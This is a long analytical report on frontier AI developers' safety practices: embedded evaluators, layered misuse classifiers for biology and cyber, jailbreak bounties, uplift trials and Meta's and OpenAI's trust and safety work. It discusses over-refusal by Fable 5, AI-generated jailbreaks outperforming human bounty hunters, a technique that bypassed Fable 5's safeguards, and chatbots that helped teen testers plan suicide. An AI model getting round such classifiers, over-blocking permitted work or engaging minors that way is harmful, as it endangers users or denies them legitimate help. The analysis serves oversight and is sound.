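- Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

An outsider with ordinary access to a model could investigate the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. Investigating the first requires information about training, and investigating the third requires records of what the model did for employees.

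Leading developers publicly supported embedded evaluators in September 2026. More than 100 people soon signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks companies to use several evaluators with different expertise. The document says these evaluators should control what they write and disclose how much access they had. It also says an evaluator should not belong to an AI company, do significant other business with it or accept payment that depends on the findings.

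Anthropic was among the first to act, announcing on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company they assess or hold shares in it. Whether Accenture would meet the Forum's stricter condition depends on what other business it does with Anthropic.

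Over the previous year, METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised one METR review as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low. These judgements are compatible, because a reviewer may think today's models are safe enough for other reasons and still doubt that the company's methods would identify a dangerous one. Such reviews begin to fill the gap that the Index found, although METR examined Anthropic's wider account of risk as well as its tests.

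Embedding evaluators in a company could still achieve little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may lack the access or resources they need, or that companies may ignore their findings when making decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results. Readers could then see which claims the evaluators had checked, and a company would find it harder to present a narrow finding as a general endorsement.

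### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information they had mishandled.

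The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had cited the way he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside monitors.

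The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about confidential material even if the researchers shared it for good reasons, and the researchers may have followed the rules as they understood them. Either way, the case could make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. A company that invites evaluators in can reduce this problem by stating in advance what its staff may share.

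On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work within OpenAI for four months and investigate the four areas that correspond to Apollo's claims about subversion. OpenAI has limited their access but agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This matters because finding no problems means much less if the evaluators could not see the relevant records.

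In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo's access is narrower than that. The pilot might lead to fuller access later, as Mowshowitz hopes, but OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge when it announced the agreements.

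All these arrangements are voluntary, but from January 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The company can pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor will see unredacted versions of the documents the law requires, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. The audit will cover whether the developer met its obligations under the law, including those about its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass without an auditor testing its models.

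## Safeguards against misuse and their concentration on biological weapons

When tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can withhold the model or release it with safeguards. In 2025, the strongest safeguards at several frontier developers were against biological and chemical weapons. Cybersecurity has since become a second focus, especially after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved in 2026 to be exceptionally good at finding software flaws.

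### The layers of a safeguard

Developers combine several safeguards because each one misses some misuse. The most basic is refusal training, in which developers reward the model during post-training for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but determined users have repeatedly found prompts that get models to comply anyway.

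Safeguard classifiers add a check that doesn't depend on the model's own behaviour. An input classifier screens the user's prompt and an output classifier screens the answer. Anthropic (2026) still publishes plans from October 2024 beside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In those plans, the output classifier updates its score with each fragment of text, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" on artificial examples. Staff write rules about what to block and what to allow, a language model produces many prompts and answers of both kinds, and the classifiers learn to tell them apart. In early 2025 the company tested a version of Claude with 10,000 artificial attacks. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed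 to run the model by about 24%.

A newer design saves some of that computing power. The cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 work in two stages, according to SC Media. A probe first screens the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, for signs of misuse. A classifier then makes the final decision on anything the probe flags.

Companies can also adjust safeguards to the customer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions than the public Fable 5.2. For everyone else, monitoring continues after the model has answered. A small, cheap model can scan past conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model, which can take longer to examine them because no user is waiting.

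Monitoring requires records, but Anthropic offers many customers an arrangement under which it keeps none. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) acknowledges that extending this arrangement to everyone would greatly hamper the company's efforts to detect misuse. After an internal review in March 2026, Anthropic began a major project to change how it retains data for certain future models.

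The last layer is the response to an attack that gets through. A company can close accounts, alert the authorities and retrain its classifiers. Fable 5 needed such a response soon after its June 2026 release, when a technique for bypassing its safeguards prompted US export controls. The model returned about three weeks after its launch with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, a practice the Future of Life Institute lists among the company's strengths.

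### Why rare misuse is hard to catch

Even an accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms if what it looks for is very rare. Suppose 10 of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will catch 9 or 10 harmful conversations and flag about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

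The problem is smaller if the classifier covers only a narrow topic. The next table uses invented topic sizes and assumes that all 10 harmful conversations fall within the topic.

| Topic | Innocent conversations | Wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 999,990 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Advanced biology | 19,990 | 0.1% | 20 | 32% |
| Advanced biology, with a cruder classifier | 19,990 | 1% | 200 | 4.5% |
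| Programming, with the same crude classifier | 299,990 | 1% | 3,000 | 0.3% |

A developer can therefore use a much cruder classifier for advanced biology than for programming, because it will affect far fewer innocent people. Two-stage systems also reduce false alarms. If a probe that needs little compute flags 2% of innocent conversations and a slower classifier wrongly confirms 5% of those, the overall false alarm rate is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%, and the slower classifier reads only a small part of the traffic.

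A false alarm also does less harm if the user still gets an answer, which is one advantage of switching to a weaker model, as Fable does, over refusing outright.

Because of a lapse at Anthropic, the company's biology classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. That is about nine for every million exchanges, although one transcript can contain several exchanges.

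Nearly all of these came from people doing their jobs, with 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of 133 million exchanges would have raised about 133,000 false alarms and possibly caught no real attackers. However, contractors are not typical users, and someone planning an attack might prefer an ordinary account.

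The lapse also showed that layers can fail together. The same setting switched off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic could find the traffic later only by going back to the raw transcripts. The company concluded that it was now more likely to have similar gaps it did not know about.

### What each developer protects against

Anthropic introduced its strongest protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under a standard it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require them, though it had not established this. Anthropic's May 2025 report on the standard lists classifiers, monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty (rewards for outsiders who find flaws), intelligence on attackers, and rapid response. Anthropic applied the standard mainly to chemical and biological weapons, as it acknowledged when it rewrote its safety framework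 (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a two-stage monitor, which first checks whether a conversation concerns biology and then examines the content. OpenAI could also ban accounts.

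The other three companies have disclosed less. The table summarises their main protections and those of Anthropic and OpenAI, based on documents published in 2025 and 2026.

| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers since Claude Opus 4; Fable models pass many research questions to a weaker model | Classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model; vetted organisations get fewer restrictions |
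| OpenAI | Refusal training, two-stage monitoring and account bans since ChatGPT agent | Extra safeguards since it first rated a model High in February 2026; restricted access to Astra's most advanced abilities |
| Google DeepMind | Extra precautions when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning level in August 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro above the early-warning level but below the threshold for the strictest measures |
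| Meta | Filtered training data, refusal training and outer safeguards on Muse Spark | Rated the risk moderate |
| xAI | Refusal training and a filter on prompts since Grok 4 | Mainly refusal training |

xAI's filter is the simplest example of the focus on biology, since the company built a special filter for biological and chemical weapons but reported no equivalent for hacking. Its model card for Grok 4.1 reported that the filter missed 3% of test prompts on restricted biology and none on restricted chemistry. When the testers added attempts to get around the filter, it missed 20% and 12%. These tests don't show how often the filter stopped legitimate questions.

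Meta's test results for Muse Spark also gave it a stronger reason to add protections for biology than for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind is the main exception, because its early warning for Gemini 3.1 Pro concerned cyberattacks.

Anthropic went furthest in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Many students and doctors got answers from a weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while researchers improved the classifier. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In testing, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

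Fable 5 could then help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, which made it unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic wants to serve researchers in those fields through its programme for verified life-science organisations.

### How far cybersecurity has caught up

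Anthropic initially kept Mythos Preview from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to organisations that protect important software. When Fable 5 brought similar abilities to ordinary customers, the company needed classifiers that could distinguish attack from defence. This is hard because attackers and defenders may both begin by looking for a system's flaws.

Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories when it brought Fable 5 back.

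| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk, with legitimate uses | Testing an organisation's defences by attacking them; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk, with legitimate uses | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
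| Benign | Writing secure code; repairing known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The third category contains much of what Anthropic calls the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that it blocks so as to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin lets fewer attacks through but causes more false alarms.

In September, Anthropic loosened one restriction by letting all Fable 5.1 customers search source code for vulnerabilities, according to its *System Card* (2026). The company chose a wide safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. The safeguards set off fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but triggered more readily than those on Opus 5.

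False alarms measurably lowered Fable 5.1's test scores. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so a gap between their scores on the same test can show the effect of the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) pointed out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model carries out tasks through a computer's command line. The cybersecurity safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A biology filter would rarely affect such a test.

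On some of Anthropic's models, safeguards against hacking now go further than those against biological misuse. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Opus 5 passes higher-risk hacking requests to an older model but has no such arrangement for biology, because its biological abilities do not reach Fable 5's level. Opus 5.5, which is more capable, has this arrangement for both.

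Classifiers for biology are still more accurate than those for cybersecurity. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request before the model has answered, the company charges the customer only in the categories where it makes the fewest mistakes. As of September 2026, these were biology, attempts to copy the model's reasoning, and the development of frontier language models. Anthropic did not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, the only other category.

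OpenAI's Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in any area, and it did so in cybersecurity rather than biology. Governments have also pushed for more attention to cybersecurity. According to the Future of Life Institute, restrictions similar to those on Fable 5 later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

The claim that the strongest protections are concentrated on biology is therefore truer of 2025 than of late 2026. It still holds for xAI's published filters, the accuracy of Anthropic's classifiers, and some of Anthropic's risk analysis. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report devotes two of its threat models to chemical and biological weapons.

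### Machines against the bug bounty

A classifier's value depends on how well it withstands attempts to defeat it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get a model to break its rules whatever the question. According to SecurityWeek, the company ran an external bounty for more than 1,000 hours before releasing Fable 5, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

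In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of outperforming its hundreds of bounty participants with its own method. In October it announced that an automated system had done so. Staff compared the system with the bounties that the company had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, using the same 8 questions and 3 generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had lasted weeks to months.

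Anthropic designed and judged this comparison itself, and the comparison covered only biology. The published summary doesn't show how much useful help the winning attacks obtained, so a win over the best human entry does not necessarily mean that the classifiers failed badly.

If an automated search can do better in two days than people did in months, then 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing without a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of safety than it seemed in June. Anthropic can also use the search system defensively, by attacking each new classifier before releasing it and training the next one on the results. Well-funded attackers may be able to build a similar system, but they would have to try it on a service that monitors its users and can close their accounts.

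### How much models help people build biological weapons

The case for strong biology safeguards depends partly on uplift, the extra success a person gains from a model's help. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group a model and another group only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare their results.

| Trial | Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams planned a biological attack on paper | No significant difference between teams with and without a model |
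| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat | GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students; neither gain was significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score of 25% without a model and 63% with Claude Opus 4 |
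| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | Novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer | Novices with models were about four times as accurate |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026 | 153 novices tried a series of laboratory tasks over several weeks | 5.2% completed the main tasks with models and 6.6% without |

The trials from 2025 onwards suggest that models have become very helpful with written work, but the laboratory study found no such effect on practical work. This matters because someone with a good plan still needs to be able to carry it out.

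However, the laboratory study can't rule out an important effect. Its percentages represent only four successes in one group and five in the other. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. After combining the results, the researchers estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the model was a hindrance, to 2.62, which would mean it more than doubled the chance of success.

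The models in that study also date from mid-2025. Anthropic now judges that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift and that it outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that the model saved even experts substantial time. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also concluded, though without certainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

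These are the company's own assessments, and a controlled trial would be better evidence. But trials take months, and the company may have replaced the model by the time one ends.

### Why biology came first

The best argument for starting with biology is the severity of the possible harm. An infectious disease can spread far beyond the place of the attack, and nobody can undo its release. Most damage from hacking is easier to limit, although an attack on hospitals or an electricity grid could also kill people. Anthropic gave severity as its reason for blocking so many harmless biology questions on Fable 5.

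Requests about biological weapons are also easier to separate from other chatbot requests. Few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and governments already keep lists of the most dangerous ones. The boundary is less clear within professional research. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and Anthropic points out that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. As a result, Anthropic's classifiers can now allow most health questions but still block a good deal of legitimate research.

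Blocking biology also has a lower commercial cost. Programming is one of the main uses of frontier models, and a clumsy cybersecurity filter interferes with it. Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, but a version that blocked almost all programming would have been of little use to many of its customers. Developers could also draw on biosecurity specialists who had worked on the misuse of research for decades.

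Severity is part of a company's threat model, but the other reasons for focusing on biology would apply even if the company considered hacking equally dangerous. A strong biology classifier is therefore limited evidence that its developer fears biological weapons most.

### The case against the concentration

Some critics doubt that language models increase the danger enough to justify the inconvenience of the safeguards. The mixed results of the uplift trials make this doubt reasonable, particularly for models released before 2025. Companies reply that they can't wait for proof, because it might come in the form of an attack. This reply is stronger when the safeguards impose little burden and are easy to reverse. It was weakest for Fable 5 at launch, when the safety margin caught many questions that were almost certainly harmless, though Anthropic reduced the margin within two months.

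Another objection is that other kinds of misuse happen far more often. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It has 37 pages on cyber operations, 40 on influence operations, 30 on surveillance and 10 on biology. Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones, so the page counts do not measure how common each kind of misuse is, but they show that the company found plenty of serious misuse outside biology.

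Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) explains that the biology chapter covers five cases of scientists whose research could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that the company blocked them. Such research is not evidence that anyone intended to build a weapon, but the cases suggest that the danger doesn't come only from novices, who were the subjects of most uplift trials.

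Defenders of the concentration on biological weapons can answer that a rare harm deserves more protection if it is severe enough. Suppose a model without safeguards had a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an outbreak that killed a million people. Safeguards that eliminated this risk would save an average of 100 lives a year. But nobody knows whether the true chance is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. If it is one in 10 million, the same safeguards would save an average of one life every ten years.

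The concentration of classifiers on biology also makes other harms look more neglected than they are. A classifier works best when the text reveals the danger. Many messages in an influence operation look like ordinary political writing, and the wrongdoing shows in who controls the accounts and how they work together. Investigators can find these patterns, so a company may do much of its work against propaganda and surveillance without a special classifier. This answers part of the objection, but it does not show that those investigations have enough staff.

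The most difficult objection is that safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT no longer prevent much if an attacker can download an equally capable model with public weights. Anthropic accepts a version of this reasoning in cybersecurity. It wants Fable to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, because blocking this work would mainly hinder defenders. The same reasoning would support relaxing a biology safeguard once public models offered the same help.

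Safeguards can still be useful while the best closed models remain ahead of public ones. If public models reach the same ability nine months later, the safeguards give governments nine months to prepare. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures would also help against attackers who used a public model or no AI at all.

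Developers of open-weight models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that remains in place when other people run the model. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI filtered out such material and then trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous in biology as possible. That version did not reach the company's High threshold. OpenAI found that it added little to what other public models could already do, but a more capable model might not pass the same test.

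## Product trust and safety: harmful content, children and mental health

Trust and safety, the work against everyday product harms, covers two very different jobs at Meta. The company moderates what people post on Facebook and Instagram, and it decides what its own AI models may produce. The common claim that Meta favours trust and safety over research on controlling advanced AI does not separate the two.

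### Moderation on Facebook and Instagram

Wagner (2021), in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*, reported that the company had spent this money since the 2016 US election and had 40,000 people on the work, including outside contractors who review posts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the US Senate in January 2024 that the workforce was still around 40,000 and that total spending had passed $20 billion, including about $5 billion in 2023. Meta does not separate security from moderation in these figures, but no developer has reported anything close to them for alignment research. Anthropic says the total number of people who work on safeguarding is in the hundreds.

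The table gives some of Meta's most recent enforcement figures, taken from its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and its report (2026) under the European Union's code on disinformation.

| What Meta measured | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads removed | 2025 | Over 159 million |
| Accounts removed for links to scam centres | 2025 | 10.9 million |
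| Fake Facebook accounts acted against | October–December 2025 | 1.1 billion |
| Reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house | October–December 2025 | Over 2.6 million |
| Ads removed for apps that make fake nude images of real people | November 2025–January 2026 | Over 344,000 |
| Precision of enforcement | End of June 2026 | About 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram |

Meta's precision figure is the share of its actions against content that were correct, so 91% implies that about nine in every hundred were mistakes. Meta has also given a more flattering figure, that its mistakes amount to less than 0.1% of everything people post. Both can be true because Meta takes no action on most posts. But people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

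### What an enforcement count measures

The number of removals depends on both how much abuse there is and what share of it a company catches. If scammers submit 100 million ads and the company removes 80% of them, it reports 80 million removals and 20 million ads get through. If scammers then submit 200 million and the company catches only 60%, it could present the rise to 120 million removals as progress, even though the number of ads that get through has quadrupled to 80 million.

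Meta's count of fake accounts has this problem. The company acted against 692 million on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, a 59% increase. Over the same period, its estimate of fake accounts rose from about 4% of daily users to 5%, so more abuse probably explains at least part of the increase in enforcement.

Some percentages are misleading too. Meta removed 92% of those 159 million scam ads before anyone reported them, but that figure is not a detection rate because it excludes ads that Meta missed and nobody reported.

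Prevalence, the share of all views that go to forbidden content, is a better measure of what users experience. Meta estimates it by labelling a sample, so a change in labelling can change the estimate even when actual prevalence stays the same. Its estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to new training and procedures for its reviewers.

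Counts from chatbot companies are also hard to interpret. OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports of child exploitation to the same US clearing house in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. By then it had many more users, more ways for them to upload images, and better detection, but the total doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

### The January 2025 changes

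In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta's automated systems would still look for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but they would stop searching for less severe violations, and Meta would wait for users to report those.

Meta wanted to remove fewer legitimate posts, and it reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 75%. However, the first data after the policy changes also showed more bullying, harassment and violent content, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Violent and graphic content has since become much more common on Facebook.

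| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and its own efforts to make fewer mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to its detection technology |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

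The share roughly tripled in eighteen months, though it is only about one view in 500. The new policy is probably not the only cause, and the 2026 war in Iran may have contributed. Meta had also said it would begin using AI to help measure prevalence in that year's reports, so the first and last figures may not be strictly comparable. Prevalence stayed steady for most other kinds of forbidden content. Still, a company that put content integrity first would probably not have chosen to search less for forbidden content.

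The old staff figures will also become a poor guide as the work changes. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced that AI would take over more enforcement over the next few years and that the company would rely less on outside moderation firms. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta selected these results from its own tests. If they hold up, the company could employ far fewer moderators and protect its users better.

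### Teenagers and the $17 billion settlement

Meta's safety work for teenagers has mostly followed scandals and lawsuits. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health, and 29 states sued Meta in 2023. Meta later gave teenagers separate accounts with tighter limits on messages and content.

The states' case went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026 and ended in its second week. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), an Associated Press report. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) describes the sum as a maximum and includes the District of Columbia and several territories in the settlement. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) counts 51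 attorneys general.

Under its proposed settlement with states, Meta will set a hard cap on children's daily use and stop push notifications during school hours. It will also check ages more reliably, give parents better controls, and limit features that invite comparison, such as "like" counts. Gulf News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) notes that the deal ties child-safety reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube, so some of Meta's changes may depend on what those companies do.

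The payment is larger than everything Meta had spent on safety and security by 2021, but it is a penalty and doesn't count as part of the company's safety effort. The case also concerned the design of Facebook and Instagram, not AI models.

Outsiders doubt how well the earlier protections worked. Fairplay, which campaigns against the marketing of technology to children, judged Instagram's teen-safety tools "woefully ineffective" in *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025). Only 8 of the 47 tools tested worked as advertised. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who led the testing, later testified at the Oakland trial that Meta consistently put profit before safety. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record at the same trial.

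### Meta's rules for chatbots and minors

Meta had detailed rules for its chatbots before any scandal, but some of them allowed harmful behavior. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* recounts that in August 2025 Reuters obtained a document of more than 200 pages that called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the Reuters report carried by Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, along with its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them.

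A series of changes followed.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Chatbots stop discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers; access to sexualised characters restricted |
| October 2025 | Meta announces that parents will be able to block AI characters and see what topics their children discuss |
| January 2026 | Meta suspends teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version is ready |
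| July 2026 | Meta announces alerts to parents when a teenager's AI chats suggest a risk of suicide |
| October 2026 | Parental supervision reaches the Meta AI app |

A Meta spokesperson admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). Under the new standard, set out by Mosseri and Wang (2025) in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, a chatbot should not give a teenager an answer that would seem out of place in a film rated for ages 13 and up. Meta also applies the rules to users who say they are adults but whom its software takes for teenagers. The company says it will alert parents if a teenager's AI chats suggest suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). The October controls let parents see the topics of their children's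 conversations but not the conversations themselves, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

It is unclear how much safer these changes have made teenagers. A 2025 assessment by Common Sense Media, done before most of the changes in the table, found that Meta AI missed clear signs of self-harm and suicide risk, and sometimes helped testers posing as teenagers to plan a joint suicide or a bullying campaign.

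### What Meta reports about Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company's main safety report on a new model, from April 2026, is largely about topics other than harmful content. This suggests that Meta's AI staff don't share the focus on content that people attribute to the company.

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, loss of control | 56 |
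| Model behaviour, such as honesty, flattery and scheming | 44 |
| Resistance to attacks and jailbreaks | 23 |
| Content safety, including suicide, violent crime and rules for minors | 3 |

The three pages on content in Meta's report describe a serious process. Meta sorts possible harms into dozens of categories, puts suicide and self-harm in the most severe tier, and measures how often the model breaks the rules in each category and language. It separately tests a stricter set of rules for users under 18. Meta AI met the company's requirements in every category, but the report gives neither the requirements nor the violation rates. By contrast, it gives the model's score on biological and chemical weapons tests to a tenth of a percentage point.

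Meta set those undisclosed requirements partly by looking at competitors, including other assistants with a version for young people. This may explain why Meta contractors reportedly used fake teenage accounts to try dangerous questions on rival chatbots, as *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) described in June. Comparison with rivals can show that a product is weaker than others, but not whether the whole industry is bad at helping suicidal teenagers.

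Page counts show how much a company discloses about a subject, not how much work it does on it. The teams that wrote the report work on preparedness, alignment and AI security, and Meta's framework for severe risks gave them a reason to cover preparedness at length. A much larger content team may publish almost nothing. Some of the 23 pages on attacks also concern content, since they report how easily someone can get the model to break Meta's content policy. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, has no separate section on content safety or minors, but one of its jailbreak tests found that attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 25.2% for the earlier model.

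So the claim that Meta emphasises content integrity is true of the company as a whole, if measured by staff and money. It is unproven for Meta's work on AI models, and the company's published reports on its newest models are some evidence against it. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D- for current harms, below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud at C-. That grade reflects safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, incidents and military use of AI, and depends little on how well Meta moderates Facebook.

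### OpenAI and users in crisis

Hundreds of millions of people confide in ChatGPT, though OpenAI has no social network on Meta's scale. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in how to end his life. ChatGPT gave him links to expert help but also advice and encouragement, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the suit that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls the following month. Seven more suits followed in November.

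In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. A similar share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With this many people involved, even a small rate of bad answers matters. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused this distress, since many people in crisis will look for someone or something to talk to.

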